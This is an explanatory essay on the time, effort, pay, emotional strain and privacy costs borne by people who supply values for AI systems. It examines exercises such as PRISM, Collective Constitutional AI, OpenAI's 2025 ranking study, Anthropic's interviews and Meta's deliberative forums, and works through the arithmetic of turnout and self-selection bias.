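# What it costs people to supply values for AI systems

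## Why AI developers ask people for values, and what asking costs them

Value elicitation means asking people for judgements, rules or preferences to guide how an AI system behaves. Since 2023 the makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have run or funded such exercises, in which members of the public discuss how a model should behave, vote on rules for it or rank its answers. Participants give up time, attention and some patience. How much they give up affects who takes part and how carefully they answer.

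Developers ask people for values for several reasons. A chatbot needs a default way to handle a question about abortion or an argument about party politics. In *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of one exercise in asking people for values, OpenAI says that no single person or institution should set these defaults for everyone. Asking can also expose faults that staff have missed, such as a rule worded so loosely that readers interpret it differently. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that humanity should keep the power to choose its own future, so powerful systems, including AI, ought to follow what people want on reflection.

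It is debatable whether the exercises achieve this. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) reviews a scheme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public. It reports a complaint from Marci Harris, of the civic-technology group Pop Vox, that a consultation with no binding effect is merely market research. The complaint also bears on what taking part costs people, since someone may gladly give an evening to help make a decision but resent giving it to market research.

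### How human judgements enter a model

People most often supply values by ranking responses. A developer shows a person a prompt and several candidate responses, and the person puts them in order. Ranking four responses produces six comparisons between pairs (first over second, first over third, and so on). The developer uses many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. The chatbot then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them, which extends people's judgements to responses they never saw. Training adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback.

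People can also supply rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method it calls Constitutional AI, which starts from a written list of principles. According to Fortune (2026), the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so the developer no longer relies on human feedback alone. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that the company also uses the document to rank responses and produce synthetic training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles far more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. One rule can also cover thousands of conversations, while a ranking concerns a single prompt. But somebody has to interpret the rule, and Moats and Ganguly point out that it is often unclear whether a response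 upholds a principle, or which principle should give way when two conflict.

A company can also ask people for advice but write the rules itself. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people and asked them to rank four responses to each of a set of prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses in the order the Spec seemed to require. Where the two rankings differed, researchers and automated tools drafted amendments, and an internal review adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. The participants did the same task as people whose rankings train a reward model, but their rankings went to a review inside the company. Anthropic's current rules are also a company document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith et al. (2026) thank colleagues and external reviewers for their contributions and state that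 the text directly shapes how Claude behaves.

### Three formats

In a deliberative poll, a participant answers a survey, reads balanced material, talks the issue over in a small group, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The idea is that people's views after reflection are a better guide than their first reactions. Common Ground, one of the ten teams OpenAI funded, borrowed the discussion part of this format and put three or four people at a time into video calls with an AI facilitator. According to Moats and Ganguly, the team did this because it thought that discussing a proposal tests it differently from voting on it in private.

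In a crowd constitution, participants propose rules for an AI system and vote on each other's proposals. The best-known example is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. *C3AI* (2025) briefly summarizes the steps. The public's part was to suggest guidelines and vote on them. The researchers then selected guidelines by the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and evaluated a model on the result.

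In an annotator panel, participants read AI responses and rate or rank them, usually for pay. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes what OpenAI asked of people in its 2025 exercise. Each person saw up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, then rated, from −10 to 10, six criteria that a response might meet. They could also add their own criteria. Someone who finished all 20 prompts read 80 responses and gave 120 ratings, not counting any criteria they added.

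### What taking part costs a person

Participant burden is the time, effort, emotional strain and inconvenience that taking part imposes on a person. The idea comes from survey research, where warnings about overlong interviews go back to the 1920s. Most later work builds on Norman Bradburn's account, in a paper for a 1977 conference on health surveys that some writers date to 1978. *Response Burden* (Yan and Williams, 2022) summarises his four sources of burden: the length of the interview, the effort it takes, how often researchers interview the same person, and the stress it causes. Bradburn added that burden also depends on how the respondent sees the task, and that people will put up with a heavier survey if they think it is important.

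Applied to AI, these come apart into several costs, and a format can be light on one and heavy on another.

Time is the easiest to count, but a full count would include reading the instructions, waiting for a group to assemble and travelling to any in-person meeting.

Tasks that take the same number of minutes can require quite different amounts of mental effort. A person voting on a one-line rule can often answer at once, while a person ranking four long responses has to keep all four in mind, notice how they differ and decide which difference matters, perhaps on a subject they have never thought about.

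The work is emotionally taxing because developers want the public's help mostly with hard cases, where good behaviour is contested. One prompt that Hitzig and colleagues print comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Another conversation in OpenAI's exercise centred on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

People also give up some privacy when they explain a ranking on abortion or religion, because they disclose something about themselves, in writing, to a company that may also hold their age, race and education. Bradburn's dimensions of respondent burden include how sensitive or invasive the questions feel, according to *Exploring New Insights into the Measurement and Reduction of Respondent Burden*, a session outline from the European Survey Research Association (ESRA).

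Finally, people could have spent the hour on something else. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost. It may be close to nothing for someone with a free evening, but a parent who has to find a babysitter pays a good deal to attend the same session. *Respondent Burden in Clinical Research* (Ulrich, Wallen and colleagues, 2005), which applied Bradburn's idea to medicine, counts economic hardship alongside psychological and physical hardship. Payment offsets some of this cost, but unevenly. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) observes that $10 an hour is not the same compensation in Chile as in the United States.

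The burden on people also adds up across requests. Ulrich and colleagues open with the case of a cancer patient, Mrs C., who consents to four clinical trials over a few hours and is worn out before any treatment begins. Each request might seem reasonable on its own, but nobody is responsible for the total. Something similar can happen to people who answer online surveys for a living and take several in a row, because each organiser sees only their own questionnaire.

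Less participation is not always kinder. Some patients find satisfaction and meaning in helping others through research, according to the same paper, and some people may like having a say in how a chatbot behaves. This is partly why Yan and Williams reserve the term "response burden" for what respondents feel, and treat length and difficulty as causes of that feeling. An organiser can time a session but has to ask participants how burdensome it felt. If Bradburn was right about importance, Harris's complaint also matters in practice, because the same task should feel more burdensome to people who suspect that nobody will act on their answers.

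### Why the costs rarely appear in print

Government statisticians plan for the burden their surveys place on respondents. In the United States, a federal agency must estimate how much time a survey will take each respondent and get approval before collecting any data. This requirement is the background to *An Analysis of the Relationship Between Survey Burden and Nonresponse*, a study of farm surveys. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics reports on the burden it imposes and works to targets (Green, Jones and Williams, 2009, *Measuring respondent burden in the UK Office for National Statistics*).

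AI researchers have no comparable habit. Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. Of these, 35 did not report whether participants were compensated, and ten did not report where they were recruited. Large companies can be just as brief. OpenAI's 2025 account gives the number of participants and the countries they lived in. It also reports that each reviewed five to 20 prompts, so one participant's workload could have been four times another's. It does not give the hours they spent, their pay, how many people declined or how many gave up partway.

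Reports may leave this information out without anyone meaning to hide it. A voting platform has to store votes to work, so anyone writing up the results can report how many there were. It does not have to record what participants gave up to take part. People who delete the invitation do not appear in the data, and unless the organisers counted the invitations they sent, nobody can work out later how many people were invited. Even if nobody meant to hide anything, readers cannot tell whether a panel of 1,000 came from 1,200 invitations or 50,000, which would be very different panels.

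### From the cost to the model

Burden is a problem for developers as well as participants because it changes who takes part and how they answer, and therefore what the model learns. Yan and Williams divide burden by when it occurs, into what people expect when the request arrives, what builds up while they answer, and what they feel when researchers invite them back. This division helps explain how burden affects both participation and answers.

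When people choose whether to take part, those who do may differ from those who decline. This is called self-selection, and the burden people expect contributes to it. For example, diners who had a superb or dreadful evening are more likely to review a restaurant than the many who had a decent meal. With AI, the worry is that people who have little free time or don't much like the technology will stay away.

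The burden that builds up during the task encourages satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on without giving the question the thought it needs. For example, someone might tick "satisfied" all the way down a hotel feedback form just to finish it. Other people stop partway through, or finish one round but refuse the next. Both count as attrition, the loss of participants between the start and the end of a study. Attrition can bias the results. If an evening class begins with 20 students and ends with eight, asking only those eight whether the course was too hard will make it seem easier than it was.

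The training data do not show how people arrived at their rankings. A ranking that someone agonised over enters the data in the same form as one made by picking the longest response, and a reward model trained on both will learn from both. The data also do not show who did not take part.

One way to spare people the burden of being asked is inference, which means estimating what they value from their behaviour, earlier answers or characteristics. For example, a host who has seen a guest leave the meat at three dinners might infer that the guest doesn't want it, and cook vegetables for the fourth.

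Konya and colleagues explain why large exercises must infer some votes, however willing the participants are. If each of *N* participants writes one statement, there are *N* × *N* possible votes. If each person has the attention for *k* votes, the organisers collect *k* × *N* votes, or a share of *k*/*N*. At 50 votes each, that share is 5 percent with 1,000 people and 0.5 percent with 10,000. Reading about the issue and writing statements also take attention, which lowers *k* further. The polling platform Remesh therefore estimates missing votes by collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from those of people who have made similar choices so far.

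An inference can be wrong. The guest may have disliked the host's cooking rather than meat. OpenAI faced the same uncertainty when it inferred from people's rankings which rules they might want. It acknowledged that to be certain, it would have had to go back and ask people directly about each proposed change, and it did not ask the participants about the final proposals.

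## The time, effort and pay in the main exercises

Few organisers publish the burden an exercise places on participants, but most publish enough numbers to work out part of it. Huang and colleagues counted votes in Collective Constitutional AI, the crowd constitution of 2023. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, timed crowdworkers who talked to chatbots and scored the responses. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, timed Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about what matters to them. Hitzig and colleagues give the numbers of prompts and participants in OpenAI's 2025 exercise. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers the largest of the five, a week of interviews with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. The best clue to how long those interviews took comes from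 Anthropic's (2025) trial of the same tool with 1,250 professionals.

| Exercise | People | What one person did | Time for one person | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | Cast about 38 votes and wrote about one statement | Not stated | 38,252 votes |
| PRISM | 1,500, of whom 1,396 reached the second stage | Filled in a survey, held about six conversations and scored about 49 responses | 70 minutes | About 1,630 hours |
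| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 | Gave one interview, then judged other people's values | 15 minutes | About 125 hours |
| OpenAI's 2025 exercise | About 1,000 | Ranked 20 to 80 responses and gave 30 to 120 ratings | Not stated | About 66,000 responses and 99,000 ratings |
| Anthropic's interviews | 80,508 | Gave one interview | 10 to 15 minutes in the trial | About 13,400 to 20,100 hours |

All the totals except the count of votes are estimates, and the working follows.

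### From votes and prompts to hours

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The organisers admitted only people who already knew something about generative AI. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one of their own. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38.2 each, which is not far above the minimum. Huang and colleagues report 34 votes per person, which looks like a mistake, because 38,252 divided by the 1,127 statements submitted is 33.9.

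Converting votes into hours requires a guess about how long each vote takes. At 10 to 20 seconds per vote, 38 votes take about six to 13 minutes, and all 38,252 take 106 to 213 hours. Reading the instructions and writing a statement take additional time. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, leaving 275 of the 1,127 statements for the final vote. Some of the effort spent on the removed statements was not wasted, because the ideas in the duplicates survived in other people's words.

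PRISM took participants much longer. In the first stage, they wrote instructions for an ideal chatbot, described their own values in a few sentences, rated how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy and creativity, and answered questions about their background. In the second, the researchers asked them to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model for at least one more turn, and each turn the participant scored two new answers from it. After every conversation, the participant rated how well that model had done, rated the reasons for choosing it, and wrote some feedback.

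Altogether, 1,396 people scored 68,371 responses (about 49 each) and wrote 27,172 messages (about 19 each). Responses averaged 89 words, so participants had about 4,400 words each to read on average. The researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep participants from tiring, but most of the models exceeded that limit. If they had all kept to it, the average would have been at most about 2,450 words.

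The consent form told participants to expect 55 to 65 minutes, but they took 70 on average. For the 1,396 people who reached the conversations, that comes to 1,629 hours (1,396 × 70 ÷ 60). The true total is a little higher, because the other 104 people who took the survey, about 7 percent, also gave time. Participants also faced some inconvenience that the 70 minutes don't include. The task did not work on a phone, and two attacks on the website interrupted people's sessions. Most of those affected came back hours or days later to finish.

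Moral Graph Elicitation was shorter but required a less familiar kind of thinking. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and the weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked what the model should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing the slogan protected, or when the participant had lived by that value. It then drafted a "values card" from the replies. The card briefly described what the person pays attention to when making such a choice, and the participant could edit it until it seemed right. Participants also chose among other people's values and read three short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another.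 For each story, they judged whether that person had become wiser.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 percent of participants ended up with a card. They put the time at 15 minutes, which comes to 125 hours for 500 participants. However, they call the 15 minutes a median in one place and an average in another, and only an average gives a reliable total. If it is a median, 125 hours may be too low, because a few slow participants usually pull the average above the median. For example, if three people take 10, 15 and 50 minutes, the median is 15 but the average is 25.

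Participants in OpenAI's exercise each worked through five to 20 prompts. The published data, after cleaning, cover 986 prompts with an average of 16.7 participants on each, so prompts were completed about 16,466 times in total. Spread over about 1,000 people, that is roughly 16 prompts each, with 66 responses to rank and 99 criteria to rate. This suggests that most participants were nearer the top of the range than the bottom. At three minutes a prompt (again a guess), they would have worked for about 50 minutes.

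Hitzig and colleagues invited participants back to rank new responses, and 685 returned. This second task had up to 20 prompts with three responses each, so a person who did the maximum both times read 80 responses in the first task and 60 in the second, for a total of 140.

The figure for Anthropic's interviews is the least certain of the five. The trial interviews lasted "about 10-15 minutes", and if the 80,508 later ones did too, they took between 13,418 and 20,127 hours in total. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is seven to 11 years of one person's full-time work. But Anthropic recruited the trial participants through crowdwork platforms, where people are used to finishing tasks. Claude users who accepted an invitation out of curiosity may have given shorter answers, or much longer ones if they had a lot to say. The length is also hard to predict because the tool adapts its follow-up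 questions to people's answers.

Unlike these exercises, deliberative polls require people to take part at a particular time, which is a burden that counting minutes doesn't capture. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held several forums on AI between 2023 and 2025, one of them for Meta. A forum takes hours rather than minutes, and everyone in a group has to keep the same hours free. A night-shift worker can vote on Polis at four in the morning, but a group discussion has to happen when the other members are awake. If nine people wait five minutes for a tenth, the group loses 45 minutes.

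Anthropic's interviews probably took eight to 12 times as many hours in total as PRISM, but each user gave about a fifth or less of the time that a PRISM participant gave. For someone deciding whether to take part, only their own 15 or 70 minutes matter. The total matters more to an organiser choosing how many people to invite, because another 10,000 people giving 15 minutes each adds up to 2,500 hours, even if none of them minds.

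### Who pays for the hours

Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. For 1,629 hours, that comes to about £14,700, a small sum for a dataset that other researchers can reuse for years. The average participant took 70 minutes, and would have received £10.50 if paid for all the time they worked. But if the payment was fixed in advance for a one-hour task, they received £9, or £7.71 an hour. With a fixed payment, an organiser who underestimates the length of a task unintentionally lowers the hourly pay, and the slowest participants lose most. These may include people who are reading in a second language or thinking hard about their answers.

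Participants could stop at any point, but the consent form warned that anyone who left partway through a stage would be paid nothing for that stage. Someone who stopped in the fifth conversation, because it had become upsetting or a child had woken up, would have done most of the work unpaid. The rule protects researchers from people who click through two questions and collect the fee, but it also penalizes participants who withdraw, especially late in a long stage.

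Collective Constitutional AI reports a pay rate for only one of its two groups of contributors. Anthropic hired people to compare the finished models, and part of their job was red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful output. Huang and colleagues state that these raters earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. The paper names the survey company that supplied the members of the public who proposed and voted on rules, but gives no rate for them, so readers cannot check whether their pay was fair.

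Users seem to have taken part in Anthropic's interviews without pay. The company invited everyone with a Claude account and thanked participants for "their time and candor", which suggests they were volunteers. At PRISM's rate of £9 an hour, their time would have cost roughly £121,000 to £181,000. That is a small sum for a large AI company, but paying people in 159 countries would have taken a lot of administration, and offering money would have changed who replied.

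Whether unpaid time is a problem depends on what people thought they were doing. Many of us answer a shop's questions about its service without expecting a fee, because it takes a few minutes and we might get better service. Anthropic writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, so Claude users who take part might also get a better product. But a paid participant on Prolific may never use the model that their ratings help to shape, so the fee has to make up for all their time and effort.

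### Strain, exposure and being asked again

Pay does not measure how hard it is to think about a subject like abortion for 15 minutes. The exercises gave people different amounts of control over which subjects they had to consider. PRISM participants chose their own topics, even in the two conversations that had to be controversial. In Moral Graph Elicitation, somebody who didn't want to discuss abortion could talk about homework instead. OpenAI's participants had less choice, because the researchers supplied the prompts. In one prompt, a parent wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. In another, a user wanted to adopt a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes.

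The same prompt is harder on some participants than on others, even though the data would show each of them as having completed one prompt. A straight participant can treat the parent's question as a puzzle about tact. A gay participant who grew up in such a family may find four responses to it painful to read, then have to decide how much it matters that a chatbot should affirm people like them.

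Existing measures do not capture how upsetting the task is for participants. Kirk and colleagues warned participants that the models might produce biased or harmful language, and afterwards ran the text through an automatic filter, which flagged only 0.06 percent of it. They caution that the filter may miss things. Even a perfect filter would not measure distress, because it checks for content such as hate, violence and sexual material. A polite, well-written answer to a question about a dying parent would pass, even if it upset the person reading it. Huang and colleagues gave people a feedback form in case they had a bad experience and received no complaints of that kind. This is mildly reassuring, but a person who found the task unpleasant may have just closed the window, since few people fill in a form about something they want to forget.

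Telling a chatbot about one's own life can be harder than reading what it writes. In the Moral Graph study, Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and they treated these participants as having relevant expertise. The value this group expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top of the results as more participants compared values. The researchers present this as a strength of the method, and it is, because the method found people with experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand. But it also means that the most useful contributions came from people who had disclosed something very private, while someone with a general opinion about abortion gave only the 15 minutes of their time.

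Some participants in Anthropic's interviews disclosed even more. A soldier in Ukraine described moments when dead people lay nearby, and a woman said she had no friends or family to confide in after her mother died. Nobody had specifically asked for these stories. Telling them may have been a relief, but it may also have been upsetting to tell them to a program that was collecting answers for a company. An interview that can draw out such stories should end by asking how the person feels.

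Participants' privacy can remain at risk after the session ends. The PRISM researchers checked the conversations for identifying details and published them under code numbers instead of names. They acknowledge that somebody might still work out who a participant is, and the conversations cover religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. The consent form gave people 14 days to withdraw their data. The published dataset's terms let participants ask for removal after that, but removal doesn't delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

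Fair sampling can add to the load on small groups. Prolific has many more workers in some countries than in others, so for participants outside Britain and the United States, Kirk and colleagues set up 33 separate studies by country and chose quotas that would represent each region about equally. This was a sensible way to counter the usual dominance of Americans and Europeans, but if every research team did it, people in small groups would receive many more requests than people in large ones. For example, if a platform has 9,500 workers from a large group and 500 from a small one, and ten studies each want 200 people from each group, then each group receives 2,000 requests. That is about one request for every five people in the large group and four for each person in the small one.

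Together, the ten studies ask 19 times as much of each person in the small group as of each person in the large one. The topics can make this imbalance worse, because researchers often ask minorities about discrimination and abuse, and members of the majority about chatbots in general. One remedy is to reuse answers that people have already given. PRISM's release helps with this if the next team checks whether the existing answers are enough before recruiting more people.

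### Is it extraction?

Some critics object to these exercises on principle. Mona Sloane and colleagues have argued that participation in machine learning can amount to extraction, in which an organisation takes people's knowledge and labour, gains credit for consulting them, and keeps the benefits. On this view, a shorter survey or a higher fee would not solve the main problem, because participants would still have no say in what happens to their answers.

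Kirk and colleagues apply the criticism to their own work. They describe PRISM as what Sloane calls "participation as work", in which people agree to do the labour and receive fair pay and credit for it. They hoped for something closer to justice, with more people involved when companies design models, but they concede that participation remained limited. As academics, they could not give participants any power over the models that companies release, and nothing guarantees participants a share of the profits if their ratings make those models more popular.

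How far the charge of exploitation holds depends on who gets the answers and who decides what to do with them. PRISM's participants had no power, but the researchers published the data for anyone to use, including critics of the companies. In Collective Constitutional AI, the public's rules did train a model, which is more influence than most surveys offer. But that model was made for a study, with the rules Anthropic was using for its Claude products as the comparison. OpenAI decided through an internal review which of the public's preferences to adopt. Anthropic's interviews fit the charge best, since the company designed the questions, ran the interviews on its own product and will decide what to do about the answers, and the users had no vote on any of it. It is still odd to call these users the most exploited, because they gave the least time, fifteen minutes each, and the complaint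 is really about their lack of a vote.

Still, many participants seem to like taking part. Those at the Stanford forums gave ratings of 8 out of 10 or higher. In the Moral Graph study, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89 percent agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position relative to other people's. In the same study, 70.3 percent had learned something about the values of others, and 75.2 percent had gained respect for other participants. Many PRISM participants wrote to the researchers unprompted to say they had enjoyed the task or learned from it.

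Participants' optional work supports the same conclusion. In OpenAI's exercise, writing extra criteria was optional, and people who only wanted to finish would have skipped it. The cleaned data contain about 15.4 criteria per prompt. If six of these were ready-made, participants wrote the other 9.4. Over 986 prompts, that makes nearly 9,300 criteria, or about nine per person.

Klingefjord and colleagues also compared their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, with voting on Polis. The comparison is more informative than a high score alone, since people tend to be polite about things they have just done. They ran two Polis votes with equivalent samples, one repeating the question from Collective Constitutional AI and one about abortion. Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation gave higher ratings on every question about legitimacy, such as whether they trusted the process. An independent repeat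 would be welcome, since the researchers were testing their own method. Still, the result suggests that people may prefer a conversation that asks more of them to a series of quick votes, and that reducing effort does not always make participation feel more worthwhile.

These findings only partly answer the charge of extraction. The ratings are good evidence against the claim that the exercises are a miserable imposition. But a person can enjoy a job and still be underpaid, and can feel well represented in a document that no company will ever follow. Sloane's objection is about how money and power are divided, which satisfaction scores don't measure. Answering it would take different evidence, such as a record of which decisions a company changed because of what participants told it.

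The ratings also come only from people who finished. Anyone who disliked the Moral Graph interview enough to leave never reached the question about feeling represented. Suppose 7 percent of those who began had left, the share PRISM lost between its two stages, and all of them would have answered no. The 89.1 percent would then fall to 0.93 × 89.1 = 83 percent, and the method would still look popular. If half had left, the figure would fall to 45 percent.

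## Who agrees to take part, and who does not

Most of the people a consultation loses never start it. Some decline the invitation, and others say they are interested but don't attend. The best record of the size of both groups comes from the Meta Community Forum of October 2023, a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave towards their users. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Meta, the owner of Facebook. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of people at each stage from the first survey to the final discussion.

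### From 16,344 people to 1,545

The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and asked them all whether they would like to join a series of online discussions and whether it could pass their email addresses to Stanford. About a third, 5,476 people, were interested. The organisers kept 1,502 of them as a control group, who would answer a second survey but not join the discussions. They invited the other 3,974 to a weekend of small video groups and question sessions with experts, and 1,545 came.

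| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Interested | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Invited to the weekend | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Controls who completed the second survey | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |
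| Estimated share willing to come | 12.1% | 12.1% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 13.0% |

The last row is calculated from the others. Chang and colleagues instead report a participation rate of 9.4 percent, which is the 1,545 participants divided by everyone surveyed. That rate understates how many people were willing, because the 1,502 controls had also said they were interested but were never invited. A better estimate is the share of people who were interested times the share of invited people who came, which is 33.5 percent × 38.9 percent, or about 13 percent.

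The correction also changes how the countries compare. By the published method, Brazil (8.4 percent) trails Germany (9.4 percent), but the organisers held back 31 percent of interested Brazilians and only 22 percent of interested Germans. With this corrected, the two countries are level. Interest is a poor guide to attendance, because ticking a box takes almost no effort. Brazilians were the most likely to express interest and the least likely to turn up.

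Even 13 percent is probably too high for the general public. YouGov's panels are opt-in, so all 16,344 people had already volunteered to answer surveys and had just finished one. The calculation leaves out people who ignore surveys.

### What a weekend costs in turnout

Of the people invited to the weekend, 38.9 percent came, while 73.8 percent of the control group completed the second survey. The 35-point gap can be attributed to the greater burden of giving up a weekend than filling in a questionnaire only if the two groups were alike to begin with. If the organisers had put the keenest survey-takers in the control group, the gap would partly reflect their keenness.

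Chang and colleagues write that people "were assigned" to the groups but do not explain how. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), which analyses data from the same event and shares two authors with the forum's report, states that assignment was random. On average, the two groups should therefore have been equally busy, equally sociable and equally curious about AI, so the gap must come from what the organisers asked of them. The outcomes are also comparable, because controls were counted only if they completed the second survey, and 1,541 of the 1,545 participants completed it too.

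The gap is therefore good evidence that a more demanding request loses people, roughly half of those who would have complied with a lighter one. It is less useful for deciding what to change, because it measures the combined effect of everything the weekend required. Participants joined up to four sessions, in groups of about five to 12, on dates they could not choose, and they had to talk to strangers on video. An organiser who halved the hours but kept the dates might recruit very few more people. To find out, the organiser would have to offer different versions of the event to randomly chosen groups of invitees.

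The gap also ranged from 45 points in Brazil to 21 in the United States. The American gap was small mainly because only 61 percent of American controls completed even the survey.

### Whether the people who came thought differently

Low turnout distorts the results only if the people who stayed away would have answered differently. Chang and colleagues tested this by comparing how participants and controls rated the proposals before the discussions, on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The two groups differed significantly on three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36, by up to 1.1 points.

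At the usual threshold, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance, or about two in 36. The results in Brazil, Spain and the United States are therefore about what two groups with identical views would produce. Thirteen significant comparisons are far more than chance would normally produce, although the same people answered all the questions, so one unrepresentative sample could affect several answers.

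The German differences also have a pattern, with participants more cautious about chatbots than the controls. They were less favourable to letting informed users do as they like with a chatbot, including having a romantic relationship with it (3.77 against 4.83), and to chatbots that use a person's online activity to personalise their replies (4.04 against 4.98). If assignment was random, the 1,005 invited Germans and the 291 controls should have held similar views, so the difference probably arose afterwards, when 60 percent of the first group and 19 percent of the second dropped away. Perhaps Germans who worried about chatbots were more willing to give up a weekend to discuss them.

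Some of the difference may still be due to chance. On five of the 13 proposals, participants' views later shifted significantly relative to those of the controls, and all five shifts went in the opposite direction from the original gap. Discussion could have caused this, but a gap that is partly due to chance also tends to shrink when measured again.

Chang and colleagues call the German differences small, and point out that participants and controls leaned the same way on each proposal. This is reasonable if a developer only wants to know which side is ahead. However, on the proposal about romantic relationships, the two groups were 1.1 points apart at the start, and participants' views moved by 0.6 points relative to the controls' over the weekend. Who attended therefore affected the German average more than what they heard there.

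The comparison has a larger limitation, which is that participants and controls had all expressed interest. It provides no information about the other 10,868 people, two-thirds of those surveyed. If people who want to discuss chatbots also tend to like them, participants and controls will share that bias, and comparing them will not reveal it. The organisers may already have the data to check. YouGov had surveyed the uninterested people too, and if that survey included the proposals, as the phrase "initial pre-survey" in the report suggests, their answers could be compared with the participants' first answers without asking anyone more questions.

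Organisers have published less about later forums. For the 2024 forum, in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports a "representative sample" of 887, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports 1,033 controls. Neither summary gives the number invited. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes participants and controls as balanced in their attitudes to AI, but this again compares only people who were recruited. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* covers a poll whose topics match the 2024 forum's. Of 1,068 Indians surveyed, 570 entered the participant and control groups, and 271 completed the second survey. The summary does not divide the 570 between the groups, so readers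 cannot work out from it how many people turned down the discussion itself.

Much the same is true of the 2025 deliberations. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on 319 Americans who discussed AI glasses for Meta. Before the discussion, they differed from controls on two of the 27 or more proposals they rated, by 0.79 and 0.76 points, which is close to what chance would produce across that many proposals. The report doesn't give the number of people surveyed, interested or invited. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes its 503 participants from the United States and India as "nationally representative samples", but also omits the numbers behind that description. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants and 273 controls, but not the number invited.

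### The arithmetic of self-selection

More of the people invited in Brazil failed to take part than in Germany, but those who did take part differed less from the controls. Nonparticipation biases a result only when it is correlated with people's opinions, and a short formula gives the size of the bias.

Suppose an organiser invites everyone in a population. Each person has a probability *p* of joining and an opinion *y*, which is 1 if they support a proposed rule and 0 if they do not. In a large sample, the share of participants who support the rule will be the average of *p* × *y* divided by the average of *p*. Subtracting the true level of support, which is the average of *y*, leaves the bias:

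bias = covariance of *p* and *y* ÷ average of *p*

The covariance is the average of *p* × *y* minus the average of *p* times the average of *y*. It is positive if supporters are more likely to join, negative if opponents are, and zero if joining is unrelated to opinion. If it is zero, even a tiny turnout causes no bias. Otherwise, a low turnout increases the bias, because the covariance is divided by a smaller number.

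Suppose 40 percent of people are keen on AI. They join at a rate of 20 percent, and 70 percent of them support the rule. The other 60 percent join at a rate of 8 percent, and 40 percent of them support it.

- True support is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52 percent.
- The average rate of joining is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 8 = 12.8 percent, about the same as in the 2023 forum.
- Out of 10,000 people invited, 800 keen people and 480 others join. Of these, 560 and 192 support the rule, so the sample shows 752 ÷ 1,280 = 58.75 percent.

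The formula gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.0752 − 0.128 × 0.52 = 0.00864, and dividing by 0.128 gives a bias of 6.75 points.

Inviting more people does not correct the error. With 100,000 invitations, 12,800 people join and the sample's figure is still 58.75 percent, while the margin of error shrinks from about 2.7 points to 0.9. The true figure of 52 percent is already outside the smaller sample's margin, and the larger sample would make a reader more confident in ruling it out.

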